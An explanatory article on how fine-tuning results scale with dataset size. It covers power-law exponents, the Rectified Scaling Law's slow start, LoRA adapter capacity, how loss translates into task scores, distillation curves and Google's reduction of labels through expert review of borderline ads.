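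*Ladder Up, Memory Down* (Zheng, Cerisara and colleagues, 2025) reports data exponents of 0.26 and 0.27 for two Qwen models fine-tuned with QLoRA on 100,000 to 500,000 mathematics problems. QLoRA is a version of LoRA that stores the frozen weights at lower precision to save memory. At 0.26, halving the reducible loss takes about 14 times the data, which is close to the pretraining figure. The data covered only a fivefold range, but the result shows that LoRA doesn't inherently produce a shallow slope. The slope may be steep here because the training set consisted largely of reworked problems from two benchmarks, so the new examples closely resembled the test problems.

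*Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge, 2026) has the most relevant numbers for a small business task. The three work at Baseten, a company that fine-tunes models for customers, and they used LoRA on the customers' own datasets. Tripling the examples from 5,000 to 15,000 lowered the total loss by about 20% on a leasing task and about 8% on a security task. Those drops correspond to exponents of about 0.20 and 0.08 if the loss floor is zero, and to higher exponents if the floor is positive.

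The percentages hardly changed between models of 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. That is close to what the multiplicative law predicts, and it suggests that the slope depends much more on the kind of data than on the size of the model. A developer therefore can't apply a general fine-tuning exponent to a specific kind of data, such as invoices.

O'Neill and colleagues also found that adding new examples reduced loss more than repeating existing ones. In all 12 comparisons, training on 10,000 different examples gave a lower loss than making twice as many passes over 5,000, by an average of 16%. With 5,000 examples, the loss on unseen data stopped improving after about two passes and then rose.

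### A slow start

A single power law can also fail when the dataset is small. In *Selecting Large Language Model to Fine-tune via Rectified Scaling Law* (2024), Lin, Huang and colleagues fully fine-tuned 30 models of up to 7 billion parameters on three datasets: English-to-Chinese translation, headline writing, and FLAN, a mixture of many short tasks. They started with 200 examples and repeatedly doubled the number, up to 1,638,400.

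In many of these runs, the first few doublings of the data each lowered the loss by only a few per cent, while later ones lowered it by about 10%. On a graph with logarithmic scales, the curve starts nearly flat, bends downwards and then becomes roughly straight. Lin and colleagues call the slow part the pre-power phase and the straight part the power phase. They proved that the usual formula can't reproduce this shape, because the formula's curve can only get shallower on these scales as the data grows.

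Their replacement, the Rectified Scaling Law, is

L = B / (D_l + D^β) + E

where D is the number of examples and B sets the scale of the reducible loss. D_l is the pre-learned data size, which represents what the model already knew about the task from pretraining. It plays a similar role to the effective data transferred in the work of Hernandez and colleagues, although D_l is added to D^β, so it is not itself a number of examples.

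An example with invented numbers shows how it produces the bend. If D_l is 100 and β is 0.5, pretraining is equivalent to 10,000 fine-tuning examples. With 100 examples, D^β is 10 and the denominator is 110. Doubling to 200 examples raises the denominator only to 114, which removes less than 4% of the reducible loss. With 1 million examples, D^β is 1,000, so D_l matters little. Doubling the data then removes 27%, close to the 29% under a pure power law.

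The new law fits much better. Its average error across all the models and datasets was 0.007, compared with 0.036 for the usual formula. Both have four adjustable parameters, so the improvement can't come from an extra one.

The loss of GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, on FLAN shows how badly a forecast can go wrong if it relies on one phase:

| Examples | Measured loss | Forecast from 200 and 3,200 examples | Forecast from 204,800 and 1,638,400 examples |
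|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 4.39 | (fitted) | 6.95 |
| 3,200 | 3.89 | (fitted) | 4.58 |
| 204,800 | 2.45 | 3.25 | (fitted) |
| 1,638,400 | 1.79 | 2.97 | (fitted) |

Each forecast is a straight line through two measurements on logarithmic scales. On the early line, loss falls by 3% with each doubling of the data, and reaching a loss of 1.79 would take about 190 billion examples, when it actually took 1.6 million. A developer who trusted this line would give up on a project that was going to work. On the late line, loss falls by about 10% per doubling and would be 6.95 with 200 examples, even though the model's loss before any fine-tuning was 4.86. A developer who used this line to plan a small dataset would expect far too much from the first few thousand examples.

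The test that Hernandez and colleagues proposed, which compares results from 1% and 10% of the data, can therefore mislead. If someone with 204,800 examples had measured GPT-2's loss at 1,600 and 12,800, a straight line through those two points would have predicted a final loss of 2.96, well above the actual 2.45. A developer needs at least one more measurement to see whether the curve is bending.

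Lin and colleagues built a method around this idea. It fine-tunes a model on a subset of the data, keeps halving the subset, and stops when a new point departs from the straight line, which suggests that the halving has reached the slow phase. It then extrapolates from the earlier points to predict the model's final result. With one-eighth of the data, the predictions correlated with the models' final results at 0.91 to 0.99. With 1/512 of the data, the correlation fell to between 0.46 and 0.91. Lin and colleagues note that the method works less well when every available point is in the slow phase.

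During the slow phase, each added example lowered the loss by less on average, even though the gain from each doubling of the data was growing. GPT-2's loss fell by 0.10 when the developer went from 200 examples to 400, and by 0.28 from 6,400 to 12,800, but the second doubling took 32 times as many new examples.

Not every model goes through a visible slow phase. Almost all of them had reached the power phase by the time their loss fell below 2.2, and stronger models got there with fewer examples. OPT-6.7B, the largest model, already had a loss of 2.02 on FLAN after 200 examples, and the old and new formulas fitted its results equally well. Today's models are much stronger than any in the study, so they would probably start in the power phase on a familiar task like reading invoices. A slow start is more likely on a task that barely appeared in the pretraining data.

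The largest gain can come from the first few hundred examples, before the curve begins. On headline writing, fine-tuning on 200 examples cut OPT-6.7B's loss from 2.86 to 1.69, and the next 1.6 million examples cut it only to 1.25. Much of the first drop may come from learning the format of the answers, since an untuned model has seen no examples showing that these headlines should be lower-case and about eight words long.

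### A larger model or more data

In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, a larger base model helped more than pretraining on more text, and both usually helped more than collecting more fine-tuning examples. With full fine-tuning, the exponent was between 0.24 and 0.52 for model size and between 0.11 and 0.21 for pretraining data.

| Task, full fine-tuning | Removed by doubling model size | Removed by doubling pretraining text | Removed by doubling examples | Extra examples that match a model twice the size |
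|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 30% | 14% | 10% | 11 times as many |
| Chinese | 21% | 11% | 9% | 5 times as many |
| Summaries | 15% | 7% | 6% | 7 times as many |

The last column comes from dividing the two exponents. Doubling the model has the same effect as multiplying the number of examples by 2^(α/β). For Python, Hernandez and colleagues found that a tenfold larger model was worth a hundredfold more data, so each doubling of the model was worth about four times as much data.

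The advantage of model size over pretraining data may be partly due to the experiment's set-up. The pretraining comparison used only the 1-billion-parameter model, trained on at least 84 billion tokens. This was more than four times the compute-optimal amount, so there was less to gain from further text. To save money, the researchers used copies of the model from partway through one long run instead of a separate run for each amount of text, which they acknowledge is not ideal. They add that translation and summarisation are fairly closed tasks, and that more varied pretraining text could matter more for creative writing.

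Results on the benefit of a larger model have been more consistent. O'Neill and colleagues fine-tuned six Qwen3 models, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, on 5,000 examples of each of four customer tasks. The exponent for model size was 0.31 to 0.40 with LoRA and 0.40 to 0.51 with full fine-tuning, in line with the translation results. These estimates have wide margins of error because they rest on only six model sizes, but the loss fell with every increase in size.

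Both of those studies compared models from the same family, and size predicts performance much less reliably across families. Among the 30 models that Lin and colleagues tested, the number of parameters correlated with final performance at 0.36 on translation and about −0.2 on the other two datasets. The losses are not perfectly comparable, because some families divide text into tokens differently. But even within the OPT family, the 6.7-billion-parameter model ended with a higher loss on FLAN than the 1.3-billion-parameter model. A developer choosing between an older large model and a newer small one would do better to fine-tune both on a sample than to compare their parameter counts.

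### LoRA or full fine-tuning

Zhang and colleagues recommended LoRA or prompt tuning for a few thousand examples, LoRA for somewhat more, and full fine-tuning for millions. They gave no general threshold for switching methods because the crossover points varied so much between tasks. They also estimated these points by extrapolation, since they tested LoRA on at most 100,000 examples and full fine-tuning on at least that many.

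Recent work supports the first part of this advice. Across 72 matched comparisons with 5,000 examples, O'Neill and colleagues found that full fine-tuning always had a loss at least as low as LoRA's, but LoRA achieved a median of 98% of full fine-tuning's improvement. The gap in loss narrowed from 0.008 for the smallest Qwen3 model to 0.003 for the 32-billion-parameter one. On the customers' own quality tests, LoRA did as well or better.

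*LoRA Without Regret* (2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines, gives the best explanation of when LoRA falls behind full fine-tuning on larger datasets. In its experiments, LoRA learned as quickly as full fine-tuning until the adapter reached its capacity, then learned more slowly. An adapter's size depends on its rank. LoRA adds the product of two thin matrices to each large weight matrix, and the rank is the shorter dimension of the thin matrices. Adapters with higher ranks kept up with full fine-tuning for longer.

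Thinking Machines suggests a way to estimate how much data an adapter can absorb. Earlier research found that a network can store about 2 bits of information per parameter, and the text in fine-tuning sets typically carries about 1 bit per token. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, a rank-1 adapter has about 3 million parameters and can hold about 6 million bits. If each invoice record is 100 tokens long, 10,000 records contain about 1 million bits, well within that adapter's capacity. Thirty million records contain about 3 billion bits, which is more than the 1.4 billion or so that even a rank-256 adapter, with 700 million parameters, can hold.

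This estimate is cautious because it assumes that the model memorises every record, and a model that learns the general rule needs fewer parameters. It agrees with a test by Baseten (2025) on writing up medical consultations, in which each answer had about 1,000 tokens. At 30,000 examples, adapters of rank 1 and 4 had begun to fall behind full fine-tuning, but those of rank 8 and above had not. Those examples contain about 30 million answer tokens, which by the same arithmetic would need about 15 million parameters. On the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, an adapter of that size would have a rank between 4 and 8.

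The advice to switch methods at around a million examples is a reasonable rule of thumb, but the right point to switch depends on the total length of the answers relative to the size of the adapter, not on the number of examples. A modest adapter could be large enough for a million one-word labels but too small for a hundred thousand long reports.

Capacity doesn't fully explain the shallow LoRA slopes in the 2024 study. The default adapter had rank 4 and about 1.9 million parameters, so by the estimate it would be near its limit at 100,000 sentence pairs. But when Zhang and colleagues raised the rank as far as 128, the loss barely changed. The training settings may be the reason. They used one learning rate for every rank, and *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning* (2026) warns that a learning rate that works well at one rank can work poorly at another.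 Thinking Machines tuned the learning rate separately for each condition and found that LoRA usually needs one about ten times higher than full fine-tuning. They also found that LoRA did noticeably worse when they applied it only to the attention layers, as the original LoRA paper had recommended, than when they applied it throughout the network.

An equal loss also doesn't guarantee an equivalent model. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025) found in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* that the two methods produce weights with very different structures. Whether LoRA better preserves a model's other abilities is still unsettled. Zhang and colleagues found that it did when they tested their translation models on languages outside the fine-tuning data. O'Neill and colleagues found that both methods damaged general instruction-following by similar amounts, and that the damage usually grew with the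 number of passes over the data.

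## What task scores show as examples are added

A company that buys an invoice reader wants to know what share of invoices it will read without a mistake. Loss is only a rough guide to that share. As a developer adds examples, loss can fall smoothly while the score rises in a straight line, jumps or levels off, depending on how long the answers are and how the developer grades them.

### From loss to score

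Suppose a record has n tokens and counts as correct only if every token is right. If the average loss per token is L, the chance that the model produces the whole record is roughly

score = e^(−n × L)

The formula assumes that only one record is acceptable and that the model picks each token with the probability it gives that token. In the invented example below, the loss halves with every tenfold increase in examples, which corresponds to a data exponent of 0.30. There is no irreducible loss, because the invoice fully determines the record.

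| Examples | Loss per token | Score on a 1-token label | Score on a 10-token field | Score on a 100-token record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.08 | 92% | 45% | 0.03% |
| 10,000 | 0.04 | 96% | 67% | 2% |
| 100,000 | 0.02 | 98% | 82% | 14% |
| 1 million | 0.01 | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 10 million | 0.005 | 99.5% | 95% | 61% |
| 100 million | 0.0025 | 99.8% | 98% | 78% |

All three scores come from the same loss curve. A developer who tested the label would see a plateau by 10,000 examples. If they tested the full record, the first 10,000 examples would seem to add almost nothing to the score. Between 100,000 and 10 million examples, each tenfold increase would add 23 or 24 points, which is a straight line on a logarithmic axis.

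Real scores can move more abruptly than this, because developers often set the model to always choose the most likely token. An answer then flips from wrong to right when the correct token becomes the most likely, even if its probability has only risen from 49% to 51%. If many test invoices depend on the same choice, such as whether 03/04 means March or April, their answers can all flip at about the same time. The score can also stay flat while the loss falls, for instance when training only raises the probability of tokens the model already had right.

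Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, took 46 tasks from an earlier study of pretraining and compared the models' scores with their loss on general text. On 18 of the tasks, or 39%, the score closely followed a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. On the other 28, the score jumped late, changed direction, got worse as the loss improved, scattered widely or showed no trend.

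Details of the set-up could change the result. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, followed a clean line in one research group's experiments and a curve that changed direction in another's. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no visible trend in one set of models only because their losses were too close together.

Fine-tuning may be more predictable, since the developer can measure loss on the task itself instead of on general text. But the BoolQ problem could easily arise there too. Comparing models trained on 5,000 and 8,000 invoices may show only noise, even if comparing 500 with 50,000 would show a clear trend.

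### The first few thousand examples

In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) measured task scores directly. They fine-tuned Llama and Mistral models on mathematics, coding, instruction following and multi-step reasoning, mostly with 100 to 10,000 examples. On every task, accuracy rose roughly as a power of the number of examples, although instruction following was less regular. The power law can't continue indefinitely because accuracy can't exceed 100%. With only a handful of dataset sizes per task, it is also hard to distinguish from a linear increase with the logarithm of the number of examples.

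The early part of the curve depends on which mistakes the researchers count. Raghavendra and colleagues sorted the wrong answers of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model by type. Formatting improved mostly within the first 100 examples, while reasoning mistakes kept declining up to the full training set, which for mathematics had 7,500 problems. Similarly, a model fine-tuned to read invoices might produce correctly formatted records after 100 examples but still get amounts wrong.

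Asking a judge which answer is better can hide this kind of error. The Llama model solved 46.5% of the test problems after training on 1,000 examples of school mathematics, but only 14.7% after training on 1,000 examples of general chat. GPT-4o, acting as the judge, still rated the chat-trained model's answers as better on 84% of the problems.

### From thousands to millions

Most of the longer curves come from distillation, in which a smaller model (the student) learns from worked answers written by another model (the teacher). In *NaturalThoughts*, Li, Emad and colleagues (2025) had the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 answer questions from many academic subjects, then trained students on random samples of its answers. The first 1,000 examples raised Llama-3.1-8B's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, from 49.1% to 57.8%. The next 499,000 raised it to 72.3%. On average, each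 of the last 400,000 examples raised the score about 1/700 as much as each of the first 1,000, but each tenfold increase in the number of examples still added at least as many points as the one before.

In *Open Thoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) built OpenThoughts3, a set of 1.2 million worked answers in mathematics, code and science. They ran more than 1,000 experiments to choose the questions and teacher models. Going from 100,000 examples to the full set raised a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B model's score from 41.0% to 53.3% on AIME 2025, a hard competition for high-school students, but only from 89.0% to 90.0% on MATH-500.

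*AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) covers the largest range of dataset sizes. It reports training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on seven datasets of mathematics and code, from 36,000 to 2.2 million examples. Scores were still rising at the largest size. The final increase nearly doubled the number of answers per question while keeping the number of questions about the same, and it raised the AIME 2025 score from 41.3% to 49.3%.

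Two other curves levelled off much sooner. In *SWE-Master*, Song, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter coding model on step-by-step records of teacher models repairing software. Its score on SWE-bench Verified, a test built from 500 real bug reports and feature requests, rose from 6.2% to 57.8% over about 60,000 training samples, with only small gains after 48,000. In *SFT-TA*, Yi, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o to identify themes in interviews with parents of children with a heart condition. They used 100 to 900 examples, and most of the improvement came by about 300.

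To compare slopes, divide the change in score by the number of tenfold increases in data:

points per tenfold = (later score − earlier score) / log₁₀(later size / earlier size)

For OpenThoughts3 on AIME 2025, that is 12.3 points divided by 1.08, or 11.4. Of the benchmarks in the table, GPQA Diamond has 198 graduate-level science questions, SuperGPQA covers many academic subjects, and LiveCodeBench has programming problems.

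| Training data and base model | Test | Examples | Scores | Points per tenfold | At the largest size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics, Llama 3 8B | GSM8K | 100 to 7,500 | 46.5% at 1,000 | Not available | Rising |
| NaturalThoughts, Llama-3.1-8B | MATH-500 | 1,000; 10,000; 100,000; 500,000 | 57.8%, 61.3%, 67.5%, 72.3% | 5.4 | Rising |
| NaturalThoughts, Llama-3.1-8B | GPQA Diamond | As above | 37.1%, 37.6%, 42.5%, 48.3% | 4.1 | Rising |
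| NaturalThoughts, Llama-3.1-8B | SuperGPQA | As above | 27.3%, 28.8%, 31.2%, 31.3% | 1.5 | Flat after 100,000 |
| NaturalThoughts, Qwen2.5-7B | GPQA Diamond | 10,000; 100,000; 500,000 | 41.8%, 42.6%, 48.6% | 4.0 | Rising |
| NaturalThoughts, Llama-3.3-70B | MATH-500 | 1,000; 10,000; 100,000 | 86.3%, 87.4%, 88.5% | 1.1 | Rising slowly |
| OpenThoughts3, Qwen2.5-7B | LiveCodeBench, 2023–24 | 100,000; 1.2 million | 43.7%, 64.5% | 19.3 | Rising |
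| OpenThoughts3, Qwen2.5-7B | AIME 2025 | As above | 41.0%, 53.3% | 11.4 | Rising |
| OpenThoughts3, Qwen2.5-7B | GPQA Diamond | As above | 51.0%, 53.7% | 2.5 | Rising slowly |
| OpenThoughts3, Qwen2.5-7B | MATH-500 | As above | 89.0%, 90.0% | 0.9 | Nearly flat |
| AceReason-Nemotron 1.1, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | AIME 2025 | 36,000 to 2.2 million | 41.3%, 49.3% (last step) | 8 points for the last near-doubling | Rising |
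| SWE-Master, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | SWE-bench Verified | 0 to 60,000 | 6.2%, 57.8% | Not defined from zero | Flat after 48,000 |
| Interview themes, GPT-4o | Judge's preference | 100 to 900 | Not available | Not available | Flat after about 300 |

Slopes calculated from only two dataset sizes are unreliable. Guha and colleagues saw dips and jumps in their curves that they could not fully explain by retraining and retesting the models. The test set-up also matters. Li and colleagues tested a Qwen2.5-7B student trained on OpenThoughts3 data and measured 41.8% on GPQA Diamond at 100,000 examples and 46.9% at 1.2 million. That is a gain of 4.7 points per tenfold increase in examples, compared with 2.5 in the figures from Guha and colleagues. Li and colleagues allowed the model answers only half as long as Guha and colleagues did, which may account for some of the difference.

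Measuring gains in points per tenfold increase in examples also makes strong models look worse at learning than they are. Between 1,000 and 100,000 examples, Llama-3.3-70B gained 1.1 points per tenfold increase on MATH-500 and Llama-3.1-8B gained 4.9. But the larger model initially got only 13.7% of the problems wrong, compared with 42.2% for the smaller one. Each tenfold increase removed about 8% of the larger model's remaining mistakes and 12% of the smaller model's, a much narrower gap. A developer who starts with a strong current model should likewise expect more data to add few points, because the model has few mistakes left to correct.

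### How the choice of data shifts the curve

The same score can require very different numbers of examples. Llama-3.1-8B reached 72.3% on MATH-500 with either 500,000 random NaturalThoughts examples or 10,000 from OpenThoughts3. On GPQA Diamond the advantage reversed, and 10,000 NaturalThoughts examples did about as well as 100,000 from OpenThoughts3. Roughly 70% of OpenThoughts3 is mathematics, whereas most NaturalThoughts questions don't resemble the problems in mathematics tests. Using examples closer to the test therefore reduced the number needed at least tenfold in both cases.

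Guha and colleagues found a similarly large effect when they kept the base model the same. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 55.3% across 12 tests after training on their 1.2 million examples, and 42.1% after training on 1.4 million examples from an older dataset called AM. They also found that questions from the two best code sources gave better results than the same number of questions spread over 16 sources, averaging 41.3%, compared with 36.4%.

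A dataset can also grow by adding questions or by adding answers to the same questions. OpenThoughts3 has 16 answers to each question, so its 1.2 million examples contain only about 75,000 questions. Guha and colleagues had compared the two options using 31,600 science examples. With exact duplicate questions removed, the average score was 36.2% with 16 answers per question and 35.0% with one, so using fewer questions did not lower the average score.

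Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found a similar result for software repair in *Klear-AgentForge*. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on datasets of up to about 66,000 records. At each dataset size, using several records per problem worked about as well as using one, and scores were still improving as the dataset grew.

Liu and colleagues, however, found that questions mattered more. They fitted the average accuracy on their seven datasets with

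accuracy = a × log₂(questions) + b × log₂(answers per question) + c

and obtained 4.8 for a and 2.6 for b. These are not points per doubling, because the researchers first rescaled both variables to have the same spread. The formula fits closely, but three fitted numbers and seven datasets leave little room for error. The first four datasets had one answer per question, and the later ones generally had more of both, so the two effects are hard to separate.

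Extra answers are probably useful in these experiments because one problem can have many good solutions. In a sample of OpenThoughts3, the reasoning averaged 11,600 tokens, long enough for two answers to the same question to reason quite differently. An invoice, by contrast, has only one correct record. A second copy would teach the model nothing new, so the developer of an invoice reader has to find more invoices.

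At 11,600 tokens each, the 1.2 million examples in OpenThoughts3 would contain about 14 billion tokens. That is about a tenth of the 140 billion tokens a 7-billion-parameter model would need at twenty tokens per parameter.

### Why curves flatten

The additional data raised the student's MATH-500 score by only one point, probably because it had little left to gain there. The same data raised its AIME 2025 score by 12 points, so it was still getting better at mathematics. Faulty marking can also hold a score down. When Guha and colleagues used a different program to extract final answers, one earlier model's MATH-500 score rose from 84.4% to 89.0%, and another model's rose from 55.0% to 82.2%. A developer whose invoice reader is stuck at 95% should therefore look through the failures before paying for more examples, because the checker or the reference records may be wrong.

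A test can also be too hard to show progress. On multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult expert questions, Qwen2.5-7B scored 12.7% before training and 10.2% after training on all 1.2 million examples.

A weak base model lowers the whole curve. After fine-tuning on the same 100,000 OpenThoughts3 examples, Llama-3.1-8B scored 37.0% on AIME 2024 and Qwen2.5-7B scored 54.3%. Wang and colleagues found a similar gap on SWE-bench Verified, where Qwen3-8B scored 38.2% after fine-tuning and Qwen3-32B scored 55.2%. There is less evidence that the base model determines where a curve stops rising. SWE-Master levelled off at 57.8%, but reinforcement learning then raised the same model's score to 61.4%, so the plateau was not the limit of what the base model could learn.

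A base model with more training isn't always a better starting point. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model that had already learned to reason at length on their data, almost all its scores fell to zero. It wrote such long chains of thought before acting that it used up its output limit without finishing the task.

Guha and colleagues found that a stronger teacher often fails to produce a better student, which suggests that the teacher's ability does not set the student's limit. DeepSeek-R1 beats the smaller reasoning model QwQ-32B by 8 points on GPQA Diamond and by 23 on another science test. Yet a student trained on 31,600 mathematics examples from QwQ-32B averaged 71.6% on mathematics tests, compared with 64.8% when the examples came from DeepSeek-R1 and 49.0% when they came from Phi-4-reasoning-plus. Because a teacher's own score is a poor guide to the student's,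 a developer would have to try several teachers on a small set of examples.

The teacher models probably didn't limit SWE-Master's score either. Slightly newer versions of its two teachers scored 68.4% and 66.2% with the same basic tools. Unless the older versions were much weaker, the student could still have learned more from them when its score leveled off.

Repetition is a better explanation for the two early plateaus. Yi and colleagues had only ten human-written themes to train on, so they reworded each one 30 times to make 300 examples. Most of the added examples were therefore rewordings of the same ten ideas. Their test also used only 100 comparisons, so it could reliably detect a preference only if it was at least about 20 points above chance. And the fine-tuned model still had room to improve. Used alone, it matched the human themes less closely than untuned GPT-4o on one of the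 measures, and its themes fitted the interviews less well. The plateau at 300 is therefore weak evidence that a text-analysis task needs only 300 varied examples.

SWE-Master's 60,000 samples may include repeats too. Song and colleagues list 12,567 records in their final training set and trained for five passes, which makes about 63,000 samples counting repeats. If that is how they counted, the curve flattened towards the end of the fourth pass through the same records, and the result is weak evidence of how a model would score after training on 48,000 different records.

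Liu and colleagues saw a similar limit on passes. Accuracy improved through the fifth pass and levelled off between the fifth and sixth. In the tests by O'Neill and colleagues, loss stopped improving much sooner, so it may be a poor signal for when to stop training a model that writes long answers. Liu and colleagues suggest that some overfitting helps with such answers. During training, the model always continues from the teacher's text, but in use it continues from its own text, including any mistakes.

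Selecting examples by a narrow rule may also leave too little variety as a dataset grows. At 10,000 and 100,000 examples, Li and colleagues got better results than random selection by choosing questions on which DeepSeek-R1 and a weaker model disagreed. Going from 100,000 to 500,000 selected examples barely improved Llama-3.1-8B, and random data scored higher at 500,000 on all four tests. The selected questions may have become too alike or too easy as the set grew. However, two of the four scores were identical to the decimal at both sizes, which is odd for separately trained models, so this result needs repeating.

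### When pretraining varies too

All these students began with pretraining that someone else had chosen. In *EvoLM*, Qi, Nie and colleagues (2025) trained more than 100 models from scratch, mainly with 1 or 4 billion parameters, to vary the data at every stage. The models learned first from general web text, then from text about mathematics, then from worked problems, and finally through reinforcement learning.

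Returns diminished at each of the first three stages. For a 1-billion-parameter model given 100,000 worked problems, raising general pretraining from 20 billion to 80 billion tokens increased the mathematics score from 8% to 15% when the most common answer in 16 attempts was scored. Another fourfold increase, to 320 billion tokens, added only 2 percentage points. Increasing the amount of text about mathematics from 2 billion to 32 billion tokens raised the single-attempt score from about 5% to 12%, after which the score levelled off.

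Qi and colleagues then varied the number of worked problems from 50,000 to 400,000, with one pass through each set. Mathematics scores rose throughout, though by less and less, while scores on other kinds of reasoning fluctuated and sometimes fell. Li and colleagues found a similar tradeoff when they tested OpenThoughts3. Between 100,000 and 1.2 million examples, Qwen2.5-7B improved on MATH-500 but dropped from 62.8% to 59.1% on MMLU-Pro, a broad academic exam. Reinforcement learning also added less after training on the extra worked problems.

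The benefit of a larger model depended on how much pretraining it had received. After fine-tuning on the same 100,000 problems, the models scored as follows on a single attempt:

| General pretraining | 1 billion parameters | 4 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 80 billion tokens | 12.1% | 11.3% |
| 160 billion tokens | 12.8% | 22.0% |

For the larger model, 80 billion tokens is the compute-optimal amount. Pretraining it on twice as many nearly doubled its score after fine-tuning, so a pretraining budget that is efficient for lowering the loss on general text can leave a model poorly prepared for a particular task.

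Training first on text from the right subject helped even more. A 1-billion-parameter model with no prior training on mathematical text solved 6.0% of a school mathematics test after fine-tuning on the 100,000 problems. The same fine-tuning produced 21.0% when the model had first been trained on 42 billion tokens of mathematical text, plus 8 billion tokens of general text to limit forgetting. Current models have already been trained on far more mathematics and business documents than these small ones, so the gain would probably be smaller for them. Still, a company with a large archive of old invoices could train on the raw documents first, without anyone having to write out the correct records.

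## How far the data can be cut without losing performance

Each correct invoice record takes a bookkeeper's time, so a developer will want to know how few are enough. Some of the largest reported reductions come from Google's advertising business. *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels* (Krause and Chang, 2025) describes replacing about 100,000 labels with fewer than 500.

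### Google's unsafe ads

The task is to decide whether an ad breaks a policy, such as a rule against clickbait. Fewer than 1% of ads in ordinary traffic are clickbait, so experts who labelled ads at random would spend almost all their time on harmless ones. Google's procedure directs them to the difficult cases:

1. A language model that has not been fine-tuned reads a description of the policy and labels a very large number of ads as clickbait or benign. Many of its labels are wrong.
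2. A program groups similar ads into clusters, separately for each label. Where a clickbait cluster overlaps a benign one, the model may be confusing the two.
3. Within each overlap, the program finds pairs of ads that are very similar but have opposite labels. If there are too many to review, it favours pairs that cover more of the range of ads.
4. Human experts judge those ads.
5. Google fine-tunes the model on a random part of the expert labels and tests it on the rest. The process then repeats with the new model until it agrees with the experts as well as they agree with one another, or until it stops improving.

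Experts disagree about borderline ads, so there is no answer key to mark against. Krause and Chang instead measure agreement with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of ads on which two raters agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. Kappa is 1 when the raters agree on every ad. Two raters who each flagged a random 5% of ads would agree on 90.5% of them, but their kappa would be 0.

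Google fine-tuned two small models on an easier policy and a harder one, using either crowd workers' labels or the experts' labels.

| | Easier policy | Harder policy |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd labels for training | about 100,000 | about 100,000 |
| Expert labels for training | 400 to 450 | about 250 |
| 1.8 billion parameters, crowd labels | 0.24 | 0.13 |
| 1.8 billion parameters, expert labels | 0.25 | 0.13 |
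| 3.25 billion parameters, crowd labels | 0.36 | 0.23 |
| 3.25 billion parameters, expert labels | 0.56 | 0.38 |
| Experts with one another | 0.81 | 0.78 |

The larger model's agreement with the experts, measured by kappa, rose by 55 to 65%, but these percentages make the change look bigger than it was because the starting points were low. The new labels closed 44% of the gap to the experts' own agreement on the easier policy and 27% on the harder one. On the easier policy, kappa rose from 0.36 to 0.56, compared with 0.81 for the experts. If the model and the experts each flagged 40% of the ads, those three values would mean agreeing on 69%, 79% and 91% of them.

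The smaller model performed about the same with only a few hundred labels, so the cut still saved work, but the model was poor at the task both before and after it. Krause and Chang describe a kappa above 0.4 as generally acceptable, and only the larger model on the easier policy reached that.

These experiments cut the training labels by a factor of about 220 to 400. The 10,000-fold figure in the title refers to larger models in production, for which the post gives no dataset sizes or scores. The experts, who worked in pairs, also labeled 150 to 250 ads per policy for testing. Counting training and test labels from both experts, the easier policy took roughly 1,300 judgments and the harder one about 800, still far fewer than 100,000. An expert's judgment presumably costs more than a crowd worker's, though.

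### Better labels or fewer examples

Google replaced crowd workers with experts and mostly ordinary ads with borderline ones, and the share of violating ads rose from about 5% to about 40% at the same time. To separate these effects, Google would have needed further runs, such as one with expert labels on 450 random ads and another with crowd labels on the selected ads, but Krause and Chang report neither.

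Label quality probably accounts for a good part of the gain. On the selected ads, the crowd labels agreed with the experts at a kappa of only 0.59 for the easier policy and 0.41 for the harder one. Under the same 40% assumption, about 20% and 28% of the crowd labels were wrong. If the mistakes were random, more data would mostly cancel them out. By a rule of thumb from learning theory, a learner needs about 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many examples when a fraction e of labels are flipped at random, which here is three to five times as many. Random noise alone therefore can't explain a 220-fold saving.

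Consistent labelling mistakes do more harm than random ones. If crowd workers always let a certain kind of misleading ad through, the model learns to do the same, and another million labels from the same workers won't correct it. Krause and Chang say their expert labels needed a kappa above 0.8 to beat crowd labels reliably, so a developer who used the same selection method with careless labelling might get no benefit.

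On the easier policy, the share of violating ads also rose, from 5% of 100,000 examples (5,000 ads) to 40% of 450 (180 ads). The number of violating ads therefore fell about 28-fold, while the number of benign ones fell about 350-fold. Most of the ads Google discarded were harmless, and many of those would have done little to improve the model.

The method's gain could also be smaller on ordinary traffic than in this test. Google tested all the models on borderline ads chosen by the new procedure. The models with expert labels had trained on ads chosen the same way, whereas the others had trained mostly on ordinary traffic.

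### How selection can beat a power law

In theory, we should expect borderline examples to greatly reduce the number of labels needed. Suppose each ad has a score between 0 and 1, and an ad breaks the policy if its score is above some unknown threshold. Labelling n randomly chosen ads narrows the threshold only to the gap between the highest-scoring benign ad and the lowest-scoring violating one. Guessing the midpoint of that gap gives an average error of about 1/(2n). Halving the error takes twice as many labels, which is a power law with an exponent of 1. Returns diminish because the gap keeps shrinking, so most new ads fall outside it and add no information.

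If the learner can choose which ad to have labelled, it picks one in the middle of the gap. Each label then halves the gap and the average error, which is 1/(4 × 2^n) after n labels. Ten chosen labels do as well as about 2,000 random ones, and 20 do as well as about 2 million.

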